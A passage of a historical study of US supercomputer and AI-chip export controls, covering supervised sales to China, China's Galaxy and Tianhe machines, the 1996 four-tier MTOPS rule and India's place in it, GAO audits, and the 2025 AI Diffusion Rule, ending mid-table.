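The remaining obstacle was supervision. The Chinese importer would not sign the formal end-user statement that Washington required of Soviet buyers, so American officials accepted a letter with most of the same information. The Commerce Department then asked for limits on the use of the data centre for at least three years, which the importer also refused. Control Data got round the refusal with a service contract that put one of its technicians on site for eighteen months, with possible visits afterwards. China agreed in principle, but did not give the technician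 unrestricted access to the machine. The Commerce Department approved the sale in October 1976, and the computer arrived in September 1979.

Because the supervising staff worked under a service contract, both governments could avoid calling them inspectors. Cray's staff seem to have played the same role at the weather centre in New Delhi a decade later.

Sales became easier after the United States recognised China in 1979 and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, as CoCom's members now favoured China over the Soviet Union. A computing institute in eastern China acquired two IBM 3032 mainframes for $15 million, and in May 1982 Washington and Tokyo agreed to approve the IBM 3033 and the Hitachi M-180, both of which Gong considers good enough to help with nuclear development. Even approved sales could be delayed. The Carter administration cleared a smaller IBM computer for a factory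 in Shenyang in July 1978, but Japan objected that it should have been the one to apply because IBM Japan had assembled the machine, and IBM did not ship it until March 1980.

### The glass room

Chinese accounts of why the country needed its own supercomputers often include a story about a glass room. Fu (2009), in *The Dawning High-performance Computer*, sets it in the late 1980s or early 1990s, when the oil-survey company BGP imported a high-performance computer that the United States had licensed only for oil exploration. The computer stood in a room with transparent walls. American engineers kept the key and could see all the data and everything the operators did. Song Jian, who headed the State Science and Technology Commission, called the glass house a disgrace to China.

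Fu cites no source for the story and gives neither the model nor the exact year, but very similar cases are better documented. When the Hong Kong Observatory received a Cray SV1 in about 1999, the American government insisted on a glass wall, round-the-clock cameras, and access for only a few cleared officers. "I can see it, but not touch it," one of the observatory's senior forecasters told Tech Monitor. On the mainland, an IBM employee named Zaphiris Christidis held the keys and usage logs for a computer at the weather service and reported to American officials. According to The Next Platform, Christidis saw nothing suspicious.

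The story's account of the supervision is therefore believable, and so is its account of how the computer was used, given the terms of the Cyber 172 sale. There is still no first-hand source for the glass walls at BGP. The story also leaves out that BGP had a Chinese supercomputer, one of the three Galaxy machines that the army's engineers built in the 1980s.

### How the Galaxy worked

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, which belongs to the Chinese army, developed the Galaxy, or Yinhe (YH-1). In *The Development and Innovation of the First Supercomputer YH-1 in China*, Si and Feng (2021) reconstruct the project from the university's closed archives and identify nuclear weapons as its main purpose. In the 1970s China wanted smaller hydrogen bombs and a neutron bomb, but its existing computers could not handle the simulations. Zhang Zhenhuan, a senior defence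 science official, told a planning conference that without supercomputers there would be no second generation of weapons. Zhang was arguing for the project, but his claim fits the American finding that supercomputers help most where a state already has test data.

Deng gave NUDT the task in March 1978. The planners expected it to take six years and cost 200 million yuan, or nearly $120 million at the official exchange rate.

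Ci Yungui, the chief designer, had almost settled on a plan based on two older American machines when a colleague obtained advertising material for the Cray-1. The team then found the Cray-1 hardware manual in the reference office of a Beijing research institute. This user's manual, about 200 pages long, described the machine's organisation and instructions but not its circuits. Ci's team dropped eight months of work and started again, aiming for a computer that could run the Cray's instructions.

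They could not get chips as fast as Cray's. The Galaxy's clock ran at 20 MHz and the Cray-1's at 80 MHz, so the designers gave the Galaxy two sets of vector circuits. At each tick it could produce two results where the Cray's single set produced one. That made up half of the difference, and Si and Feng put the Galaxy at 40 MFLOPS and the Cray-1 at 80. (The usual figure of 160 MFLOPS for the Cray assumes that it is adding and multiplying at once.)

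The Galaxy's official speed of "100 million calculations per second" counts machine instructions, not floating-point results, which makes the machine sound faster than a Cray-1. An ordinary, non-vector program needs several instructions to produce one floating-point result, so the designers multiplied 40 million results per second by three or four.

The memory chips were also slow, taking more than seven times as long to respond as the Cray's. The designers compensated by dividing the memory into 31 banks that could work at the same time. Programs often read every eighth or sixteenth number in memory, and in the Cray-1, which had 16 banks, such reads all fall on one or two banks and have to queue. Because 31 is prime, reads at any regular step spread evenly across the banks unless the step is a multiple of 31.

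The Galaxy passed its national appraisal on 6 December 1983, about eight years after the first Cray-1. It had more memory than the Cray, used less than a quarter of the power and ran longer between failures.

Chinese accounts usually describe the Galaxy as independently developed, which is true of the design and the system software. The first plan was to make every part in China too, but Ci abandoned it after a national survey found that Chinese high-speed circuits and some raw materials, such as the laminate for circuit boards, were not good enough. The defence science commission sent buyers abroad, who came back with integrated circuits, peripheral equipment and small computers to serve the main machine. Si and Feng compare this to Cray's purchases of "non-core" parts, but integrated circuits were central to a supercomputer. They do not list which chips came from abroad, so it is unclear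 how much of the processor was Chinese.

Besides the machines at NUDT and BGP, a third Galaxy went to a computing centre in Sichuan. NUDT had neglected applications software, and some users struggled to run their own programs efficiently. Approval for a successor took another five years because there was no clear demand.

### Bomb designers at the weather centre

The successor, Galaxy-II, appeared in 1992, and the National Meteorological Center in Beijing began using one in October 1993. Ten months later the CIA reported that nuclear-weapons-related work had taken place on it. The agency's Office of Scientific and Weapons Research (1994), in *The Galaxy-II Computer and Nuclear-Related Research*, thought weapons researchers were most likely testing their software before their own Galaxy-II arrived that November, as American weapons designers do with a new model. The office considered real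 design work possible but less likely, because the centre was fairly open and foreigners might notice.

The CIA analysts rated the computer's four processors together at 400 to 500 MTOPS, about the same as a Western workstation costing under $100,000. They wrote that a Cray at the centre would be much more useful for nuclear calculations, and that safeguards "could detect but not prevent" its diversion.

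China imported a Cray C92 for the same weather service in 1995. The Chinese government mentioned the purchase in *Thought Running Counter to Historical Trend* (1999), a reply to American critics that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) republished, and asked how weather forecasting could threaten American security. One answer, from the CIA report, is that weapons researchers had already used the centre's other computer, the Galaxy. This is not evidence that they used the Cray, which came with conditions that the Galaxy did not have.

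By then a second Chinese group had built a computer from commercial microprocessors, as India had with PARAM. The Dawning-1 of 1993, developed by a centre under the Chinese Academy of Sciences to escape American controls, used Motorola chips. According to Fu, it cost 2 million yuan, a hundredth of the Galaxy's budget. The centre found that buying parts in China was slow, so it sent five engineers to Silicon Valley, who returned after eleven months with the main circuit boards.

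Fu also writes that three days after the Dawning 1000 appeared in 1995, Washington lifted its embargo on computers capable of a billion operations a second. Siddhartha made a similar claim for PARAM, and the same objections apply. The Dawning 1000 was also well below the performance level that American officials had already been told they could not control.

### The sales boom and the House committee

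From January 1996, the four-tier rule allowed civilian buyers in China to get American computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Military buyers still needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS. A select committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, investigated the results as part of a wider inquiry into technology transfers to China. It released a declassified report on 25 May 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999).

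In its chapter *High Performance Computers*, the committee counted 23 unlicensed exports of machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 and 123 in 1997. It counted 434, worth $97 million, for the first nine months of 1998, but these were sales that exporters had told the government they intended to make, and some may not have happened. About three-quarters of the machines were below 4,000 MTOPS.

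The committee charged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work. It did not show that the newly imported ones were among them, and it conceded that there was little information on how China used computers for military purposes. It had stronger evidence that the imported computers were rarely checked. China had refused inspections after delivery since the early 1980s. It agreed to them in June 1998, but only if it consented, a Chinese ministry carried them out, and they took place within six months of a computer's arrival. By 12 November, American officials had completed one check on a high-performance computer.

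In the best-documented diversion, a Hong Kong dealer sold a Sun computer to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in December 1996, but delivered it the following March to a "Changsha Science and Technology Institute". China's trade ministry first denied that the Changsha institute had military ties. It later said that the institute did not exist, that the end-use statements were fictitious, and that the real buyer was a company reportedly belonging to the defence science commission. The institute's name is very close to Changsha Institute of Technology, NUDT's name until 1978, so the computer may have gone to the builders of the Galaxy. Sun got it back in November 1997.

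In a separate case, Silicon Graphics acknowledged selling the Academy a powerful computer without a licence in 1996, as the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer* reported.

The Chinese government denied acquiring American computer technology improperly. It said the United States had asked for seven inspection visits in the six months after the 1998 agreement, and China had arranged six. The committee counted only one, but both figures can be right, because the agreement covered all controlled goods and the committee counted only visits for high-performance computers, up to mid-November. China also said it had long made computers well above 2,000 MTOPS. The committee accepted that China's Galaxy-III of 1997 reached 10,000 MTOPS, but pointed out that it ran on Western microprocessors and that China could not mass-produce such machines at a reasonable cost.

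American officials defended the system by promising to improve it. William Reinsch, the responsible Commerce under secretary, told the committee that a new rule would allow more checks by having exporters ask Beijing for end-use certificates. The Chinese office that would issue the certificates reportedly had a staff of five.

Many companies complained instead that the 1996 rule burdened sellers with finding out who their customers were, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?* reported in July 1997. The industry also argued that controls were causing it to lose markets to foreign competitors, according to the same newspaper's *Of Supercomputers And National Security*. That argument was weak in China, where the committee found that American firms dominated sales and Japanese firms met resistance.

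The pace of technology was a better argument. *China Exploits U.S. Computer Advances* (Laris, 1999) describes a visit to a geology institute in Beijing where an American supercomputer that had cost more than $300,000 sat unused under a tarpaulin. The institute had replaced it with a $20,000 Sun desktop that was 562 times as fast. Any fixed limit would soon have covered ordinary office equipment. But this was a reason to keep raising the limit, and it did not resolve the committee's complaint that nobody knew where the faster machines went.

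### Tianhe-2 and the refusal of 2015

In June 2013 NUDT's Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest computer. It sustained 33.9 petaflops (33.9 million GFLOPS) on the standard ranking test, against a peak of 54.9, according to Guangzhou Daily's *全球最快超级计算机落户广州* (2013). Most of that speed came from 48,000 Intel accelerators, which are processors specialised for arithmetic.

NUDT planned to upgrade the machine with newer Intel chips. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put the university and three Chinese supercomputing centres on its Entity List, so American firms needed a special licence to supply them. The department said it believed the Tianhe computers were being used for nuclear explosive activities. In April it became public that the government had refused Intel a licence for the upgrade.

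On 20 June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi took first place with Chinese processors and twice the speed of Tianhe-2, according to China Daily's *super computer*. The refusal did not lead to TaihuLight, because it came only fourteen months earlier, which is too short a time to design a processor and build a record-breaking computer around it.

Both Chinese processor families were in use years earlier. NUDT used some of its own FeiTeng processors in Tianhe-1, which led the world ranking in 2010, and an improved version in Tianhe-2, according to *无限风光在险峰* (2017), a newspaper report from the computing centre in Tianjin. TaihuLight's processors belonged to the ShenWei family, and an earlier ShenWei chip had powered the Sunway BlueLight of 2011. *China*, from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American defence research centre, reports that BlueLight reached nearly one petaflops on a modest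 1.1 megawatts of power.

The US refusal had a clearer effect on Tianhe-2 itself. It delayed the machine's upgrade and gave NUDT a reason to finish its own accelerator, which replaced Intel's. The upgraded machine entered the world ranking in 2018, about three years later than planned.

It is less clear where the ShenWei processors were made. China Daily called them "Chinese chips", which could refer to the design alone, and the builders do not seem to have publicly named the factory. This matters because a chip designed in China may still depend on a foreign plant or foreign manufacturing equipment, and American controls on AI chips since 2022 have targeted both.

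### What China had that India lacked

India's PARAM 8000 had a peak of 1,088 MFLOPS in 1991, while NUDT claimed only 400 MFLOPS for China's Galaxy-II a year later. China's advantages became visible over the following twenty years.

One was money. The Galaxy's planned budget was more than four times what C-DAC received for its first mission, and it paid for a single design, which NUDT built three times. Like India, China had several competing teams, but it could afford to keep funding them.

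Much of the money came from military demand. *"Two Bombs and One Satellite" and Chinese Computer* (Xu and Si, 2025) describes how China's computer industry grew up with the bomb, missile and satellite programmes. NUDT's computer institute traced its origins to a naval engineering group that built its first computer in 1958. After the Galaxy struggled to find users, NUDT tied its third model to the nuclear weapons programme from the start. In India, C-DAC had to look for customers among universities and companies, while the country's nuclear and defence laboratories built their own machines.

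China also had more experience than India of making hardware. The CIA's *China* (1972) dated regular computer production there to 1962 and found a trained body of technicians. When no Chinese factory could make the Galaxy's large circuit boards, NUDT set up its own workshops. The Galaxy still needed foreign chips, as PARAM did, and the Dawning and Galaxy-III machines of the 1990s ran on Western microprocessors. But China later developed processors that could power a whole supercomputer, while imported processors soon replaced India's nearest equivalent, the ANUCO chip in PACE.

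## The four-tier computer export rule of 1996 and India's place in it

In January 1996 the United States replaced its earlier scale for supercomputer exports with a rule that sorted almost every country into one of four computer tiers. President Clinton had announced the change the previous October. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, deleted the word "supercomputer" from the regulations. After that, whether an export needed a licence depended on the machine's MTOPS rating, its destination and, in some countries, the kind of buyer.

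The bureau said it based the limits on two figures. It expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available on open markets within two years, because manufacturers were putting several fast microprocessors into one workstation and parallel-processing software was improving. It also judged that computers of 10,000 MTOPS and above had a significant number of strategic uses.

### The tiers and their limits

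| Tier | Countries | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Brazil, South Korea, Singapore, Poland and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including India, Pakistan, Israel, China and Russia | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related ones |
| 4 | 7: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | For practically any computer |

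In tier 4 the limit for Syria and Sudan was 6 MTOPS. An ordinary personal computer of 1998 rated about 400.

According to GAO's 1998 audit, officials assigned countries to tiers by six criteria: evidence of weapons programmes or other security concerns, membership of non-proliferation and export control agreements, the quality of the country's own export controls, its overall relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions, and its past licensing record. Commerce's 1990 tests had covered only a country's non-proliferation record.

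GAO does not report how officials weighed the six factors. Good relations clearly did not outweigh the rest, since Israel was in the same tier as China. A stable government did not count for much either, because Somalia and Liberia were in tier 2 while Estonia and Andorra were in tier 3. The published rule also listed Laos in both tier 2 and tier 3, which suggests haste.

India's nuclear and missile programmes and its absence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty are enough to explain its place in tier 3. Brazil, which had given up its missile programme and opened its nuclear sites, started in tier 2 with the rest of Latin America. In 1999, a year after Brazil ratified the treaty, Washington moved the country to tier 1 with Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Brazilian firms could then buy American computers of any speed without a licence.

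India's position improved a great deal, even in tier 3. The Cray X-MP/14 that it had negotiated for more than two years to buy would have rated about 235 MTOPS. Under the new rule, a civilian buyer in India could get an American computer thirty times as fast without a licence. The bureau gave the example of a 5,000 MTOPS graphics workstation, which an exporter could ship to a civilian buyer in India without a licence.

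These unlicensed sales still carried conditions. The seller had to record the date, buyer, purpose, speed and price of every machine of 2,000 MTOPS or more. The buyer could not pass the computer to a military or weapons-related user, or let nationals of tier 4 countries use it in person or over a network. Unlike Cray in New Delhi, the manufacturer did not have to provide staff to guard the machine.

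### Civilian or military: the institute in Bangalore

For a computer of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the seller had to decide which kind of buyer it had. This could be hard, as in the case of the Indian Institute of Science, whose Cray order had collapsed in December 1992.

The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998), an opinion article calling for a broad ban on high technology exports to India and Pakistan, traces the history of an IBM machine at the institute's supercomputer centre. IBM installed the machine in 1994 under a Commerce licence, and it then performed 1.4 billion operations per second. IBM upgraded it to 3.2 billion in March 1997 and to 5.8 billion in June, without a licence either time. If we read those figures as 1,400, 3,200 and 5,800 MTOPS, the 1996 rule applies as follows.

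| Rating of the machine | If the institute is a civilian buyer | If it is a military or missile-related buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 MTOPS | No licence | Normally no licence |
| 3,200 MTOPS | No licence | Licence, decided case by case |
| 5,800 MTOPS | No licence | Licence, decided case by case |
| Above 7,000 MTOPS | Licence, generally approved | Licence, decided case by case |

The word "normally" in the first row is there because the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative still applied to computers of any speed.

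If the institute was civilian, IBM could therefore make both upgrades without a licence. If it counted as a missile-related buyer, IBM needed a licence for the March upgrade, which took the machine past 2,000 MTOPS, and another for the June upgrade. Officials would then have considered the institute's part in weapons work, India's programmes as a whole, and whether the computer would have one purpose or many. Milhollin had long argued that university machines with many users were the hardest to supervise, so the last factor would probably have counted against the sale.

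IBM treated the institute as civilian. A spokesman said the company had no indication that anyone had used the machine for anything but university research. The Post article called the upgrades an apparent violation of the law, because the institute developed rocket propellants, guidance systems and nose cones, and the British government listed it as a buyer for India's missile programmes. The US Customs Service opened an investigation in June 1998, but it is unclear whether it led to charges.

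IBM's defence addressed only how the computer would be used, but the rule also required a licence for known military and missile-related users. Even honest university research would not have been enough if the institute itself was such a user. IBM almost certainly knew of the suspicion about the institute, since Washington had spent two years arguing over a Cray for it.

On the other hand, IBM could not look up how to class the institute on any official American list. Tech Monitor reported that the institute was not on Commerce's list of organisations of proliferation concern, and that the British government had named it only in February 1998, eight months after the second upgrade. In 1996 Commerce had also licensed another American firm, Digital Equipment, to supply the institute with a computer. If IBM had classed the institute as military, an official would have reviewed the sale, but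 IBM might well have got a licence.

Tech Monitor, citing an industry newsletter, described the machine differently, as an IBM computer with 32 processors and a rating above 11,000 MTOPS, which Commerce had approved for export. At that speed IBM would have needed a licence whoever the buyer was. The two accounts may use different measures, since the Post did not give its figures in MTOPS. The licence is slight evidence that the Post's figures understate the rating, because a machine of 1,400 MTOPS would have been just under the 1994 limit of 1,500. However, lower limits may have applied to some Indian buyers.

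GAO counted 19 American computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more that went to India between January 1996 and September 1997, all without individual licences. If Commerce did license an 11,000 MTOPS machine, it must have been exported before or after those months. The count is also hard to reconcile with the licensed Digital computer of 1996, unless that machine rated below 2,000 MTOPS or was exported under the old rule.

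### The Stanford study and its auditors

The administration set its limits with the help of a 1995 Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues, which found that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues judged this by comparing how hard a machine was to track with how much government and industry were willing to spend on tracking it, so "uncontrollable" did not mean that control was physically impossible.

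The study used six factors to judge how hard a computer would be to control: its power, how easily its owner could upgrade it, its size, the number sold, whether the maker sold directly or through dealers, and the price of the cheapest version. The Crays of the 1980s were easy to control by almost all of these measures. The mid-range machines of 1995 were small and sold through dealers in large numbers, and some owners could add processors without the maker's knowledge. After a model had been on the market for two years, the first buyers would begin replacing it and the maker would lose track of the old machines. The study therefore forecast that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by 1997.

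GAO accepted Goodman and colleagues' account of where the technology was heading but found two serious gaps in their work. First, they had not counted the machines in use, estimated how many were leaking to countries of concern, or calculated the cost of preventing this. Their thresholds were also vague. For instance, they put the number of machines at which tracking became difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand. Second, the Commerce and Defense departments had asked them to assess how countries of concern could use such computers militarily, but they had not done so. The government did not collect the information needed for that assessment, and the administration raised the limits despite both gaps.

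The two sides met on 16 September 1998 at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). Senator Thad Cochran, who had requested the audit, asked whether, under the study's definition, computers could become uncontrollable simply because nobody wanted to pay to control them. Harold Johnson of GAO said that one could certainly read it that way, but he would not go as far as Cochran, who suggested that the study lacked credibility.

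Johnson also said GAO had tried to find out why the limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS, when the study had found that controls would not work on computers up to at least twice that level. Commerce officials told GAO that several agencies had agreed on the figure to be conservative, and that there were no minutes. If the study was right, the United States could not enforce the limit against the buyers it worried about most.

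Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary, defended the study with market evidence. By then, manufacturers had sold thousands of computers between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS and a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000. His staff had found second-hand machines above 2,000 MTOPS on websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel. He added that Goodman's team had confidential sales figures from manufacturers, which the team could not publish.

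GAO found that American companies dominated sales abroad and that Japan and Germany had similar controls. According to its companion audit, American exporters reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries. Reinsch replied that GAO was right but had asked the wrong question, because a weapons programme did not need an industry that could compete with IBM. China, he said, needed "four or five, or maybe ten" computers, and could get them from the thousands in circulation.

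Reinsch also acknowledged that the administration had first asked which computers it could control, and only then considered national security. He argued that the reverse order made little sense, because one could design a nuclear weapon on an office PC and nobody proposed to control those. He said the Defense Department had recommended the policy because the department relied on a healthy American computer industry, which earned about half its revenue from exports.

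GAO's figures allow a rough check on the study's forecast. American firms exported 3,967 computers of at least 2,000 MTOPS between January 1996 and September 1997. Of these, 3,370 rated below 5,000 MTOPS and only 329 above 7,000. The claim about the lower range looks reasonable by this measure. The forecast for 7,000 MTOPS looks premature, because 329 is close to the bottom of the range the study gave for when tracking becomes difficult. These figures exclude sales within the United States, which would raise all of them.

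Neither side showed how many computers had been diverted. GAO asked government agencies for evidence that countries of concern had secretly upgraded American computers beyond the limits, and they provided none. Such upgrades could still have happened, since few inspectors had the training to notice them. The study made a plausible argument about how markets work, but the administration relied on it as if it had measured diversion.

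### Fewer licences, and a case in Russia

The rule immediately reduced licensing. Commerce approved 395 licences for high performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997, according to GAO. Exports rose over the same period from about 300 machines to more than 3,300, though the earlier count includes slightly slower machines. China bought 77 of the machines exported between January 1996 and September 1997, and Israel 48.

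Commerce had refused only one of 459 applications in 1995, and exporters withdrew another 63. Formal refusals were therefore already rare under the old system, and the new rule mostly spared exporters the wait for a decision.

The rule also left manufacturers to check their customers for military connections, although GAO reported that some of the information they needed was available only to the government. Commerce published guidance on warning signs and offered to check doubtful buyers if a company asked. Many company records were of little use for tracing machines. One company, for example, had listed its dealers as the final users and "resale" as the purpose of several computers.

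The worst known failure was in Russia, where exporters illegally sent 17 American computers to a nuclear weapons laboratory. On 31 July 1998 the IBM subsidiary IBM East Europe/Asia pleaded guilty to 17 violations of the export laws and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 per violation.

Critics took the case as proof that the 1996 rule was too loose. Reinsch answered that the sale was an outright violation of a clear rule. His argument had merit, because a nuclear weapons laboratory needed a licence for any computer above 2,000 MTOPS and was much easier to classify than the institute in Bangalore. But the 1996 rule did not require officials to review such a sale beforehand, and a fine two years later could punish the seller without recovering the computers.

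### The notification law

Congress responded in November 1997 with a provision in the annual defence act. From February 1998, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, even to a civilian buyer. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then had ten days to object, and an objection turned the notice into a licence application. The law also required American officials to visit every such machine after delivery.

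The level at which officials first saw a sale had dropped from 7,000 to 2,000 MTOPS, but civilian buyers still needed no licence if nobody objected. Indian newspapers nevertheless presented the change as a tighter limit on computing power. A source at C-DAC told Business Standard that it would affect particular users, such as the defence services, rather than the country as a whole. The newspaper said the first plan to suffer could be the meteorological department's replacement of its old Cray with a new one for about 500 million rupees.

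The procedure was faster than the one it partly restored. Reinsch told the Senate that agencies objected to about 15 or 16 per cent of notices. Most of the resulting applications were returned for lack of information, and many exporters never resubmitted them. It is impossible to tell how many of these abandoned sales were dangerous and how many were just too much trouble to pursue. GAO later found that the government had approved 4,092 computers for tier 3 between November 1997 and August 1999, and that only 141 of them had needed a licence.

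The visits to check on exported computers were harder to justify. By September 1998 officials had made about 66 in tier 3 countries and had a problem with one. Reinsch would say publicly only that it was not in China. Twenty visits could cost $30,000 to $40,000. Officials could confirm that a computer was still in the building, so a visit could show that it had been resold but seldom that it had been misused. Reinsch wanted to choose which machines to inspect, instead of sending staff to places where the manufacturer's repair technicians had been two weeks earlier.

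### Rising limits and clustered computers

Ordinary computers soon exceeded the limits. GAO reported in November 1999 that single processors from Motorola and AMD already rated above 2,000 MTOPS. The 700 MHz AMD Athlon, a personal computer chip, rated 2,130. For a few months, therefore, a company selling one fast PC to an Indian office had to give the American government ten days' notice. Clinton had announced a higher notification level in July, but Congress required a waiting period of about six months before such changes could take effect.

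The administration raised the tier 3 limits five times in three years.

| Announced | Civilian buyers | Military and weapons-related buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 12,500 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS |

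The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) put the 28,000 limit into the regulations that October. It also ended the separate limits for civilian and military buyers in tier 3, a distinction that had caused much trouble in Bangalore and lasted less than five years. The catch-all rule for weapons programmes remained. In January 2001 the Bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) merged tier 2 into tier 1 and raised the tier 3 limit to 85,000 MTOPS. The Bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2002) made the last increase in the table.

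The officials who chose these figures tried to keep them just ahead of the mass market. According to GAO, they expected eight-processor computers rated at about 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, so they set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. In August 1998, the chips being mass-produced in the millions were rated at about 500 MTOPS, and a buyer would have needed about fourteen to reach the civilian limit. By late 2000 the limit was four times as high, but five of the newest chips would have been enough to reach it.

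Buyers could also get round the limit by clustering, which means linking ordinary computers through a network to work on one problem. No single machine in a cluster needs to exceed the limit. By 1999 engineers had used parts that anyone could buy to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that Clinton announced the following year. GAO illustrated this with a photograph of a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India. C-DAC had built PARAM on the same principle, but by then builders no longer had to design a circuit board.

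In December 2000 GAO concluded that the control system was "ineffective" because it covered individual machines and could not stop countries of concern from clustering them. Two years earlier GAO had criticised the Stanford study for failing to prove that mid-range computers could not be controlled. GAO's new conclusion was close to the study's, but its reason was different. Goodman and colleagues had mainly worried that complete machines would leak through dealers and second-hand sales, and even in 1998 they did not think clustering should determine the limits.

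Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move data between machines by hand. A cluster totaling 70,000 MTOPS was therefore less useful to a weapons designer than a single commercial machine with that rating. But the officials also said that people in India and China had the expertise to build clusters and were working on the same types of technical problem as the American laboratories.

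GAO was equally critical of the White House's reasons for raising the limits. Congress had required the president to cover every significant military use of the computers that the change made easier to export. A 1998 Stanford study had identified 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's August 2000 report mentioned 22. The report also left out India, although GAO had found Indian organisations on the Entity List that used fast computers for military work.

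The rule's unit of measurement, MTOPS, was also unreliable. Government and industry experts told GAO that it depended too heavily on a processor's clock speed and did not reflect how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. Two computers with the same rating could differ by a factor of two in real performance. The Commerce and Defense departments agreed with most of this criticism but rejected GAO's proposal for a panel of experts, saying they were already studying the problem.

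The replacement, adjusted peak performance, came in April 2006. It is measured in weighted teraflops and calculated by multiplying each processor's peak speed on 64-bit floating-point operations by a weight (0.9 for vector processors, 0.3 for all others) and adding the results. The new limit for tier 3 was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector computer reached at a peak of about 0.83 teraflops and a parallel computer made of non-vector processors reached at 2.5. The weights made the ratings more realistic by allowing for the gap between peak and sustained speed. But officials still applied the measure to one export at a time, so it could not stop a buyer from assembling a cluster from smaller purchases.

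### Sanctions after the nuclear tests of 1998

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed at the end of the month. A law named after John Glenn, the senator who had campaigned for tight computer controls, required the United States to impose sanctions. From May the Commerce Department refused licences to export goods it controlled for nuclear or missile reasons to any Indian or Pakistani buyer.

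In November the Bureau of Export Administration (1998) wrote this policy into its regulations and added many Indian and Pakistani organisations to the Entity List. They included government bodies, state-linked companies and private firms that the bureau connected with nuclear, missile or conventional weapons. Previously, an Indian defence laboratory could have expected a decision on the merits of its case. Military organisations on the list now faced a presumption of denial, with few exceptions, for everything on the Commerce Control List, the department's catalogue of dual-use goods, which included fast computers.

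Under the 1996 rule, exporters had to work out for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military. The list helped them because the government had already decided this for the buyers on it. But the list could not keep computing power from an organisation that built its own machines. In 2000 GAO found that a listed Indian computer facility was advertising a new design based on clusters of workstations and commercially available network parts.

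The United States began to remove Indian names from the Entity List within eighteen months. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations Entity List* (2000) removed 51 organisations in March 2000, days before Clinton visited India. By then Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott and India's foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, had been negotiating over India's nuclear tests for almost two years. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, although signing the test ban had been one of Washington's main requests.

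President George W. Bush waived the remaining sanctions on India and Pakistan on 22 September 2001. The Bureau of Export Administration's *India and Pakistan* (2001) ended the policy of automatic denial and removed more organisations from the list. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban in Afghanistan, so the waiver probably had more to do with Pakistan than with anything India had offered.

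Negotiation played a larger part in the later easing of restrictions. In January 2004 India and the United States announced reciprocal steps on space, civil nuclear energy and high technology trade, and that September the United States removed the headquarters of India's space agency from the Entity List. India passed a stricter export control law in 2005 and later put its civilian reactors under international inspection as part of a nuclear agreement with the United States. In January 2011 the United States removed nine more space and defence organisations from the list, including Bharat Dynamics, which assembles India's missiles. BARC, the nuclear laboratory that had built ANUPAM, remained on the list until January 2025.

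## US rules on AI chips, from the three-tier rule of 2025 to November 2026

Companies train AI models on chips that do the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers at once, much like the Intel accelerators in China's Tianhe-2. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and a large AI data centre links tens of thousands of them into one parallel computer. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's export control office, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security, began to require licences for sending China the most advanced of these chips and the equipment its factories would need to make their own. The bureau feared China would use the chips for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. A year later it extended the requirement to several dozen other countries, including the Gulf states, and to companies anywhere with their headquarters or parent company in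 China or another state under an American arms embargo. In December 2024 it also restricted the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau issued a rule that covered the whole world, whereas the earlier rules had all targeted particular countries or companies.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed that requirement depending on the destination, the quantity and the buyer. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

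| Group | Members | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | Generally no licence, if the buyer certified that it would meet certain conditions |
| Middle | Everyone else, including India and Brazil | Licence, generally approved up to a national cap and refused above it |
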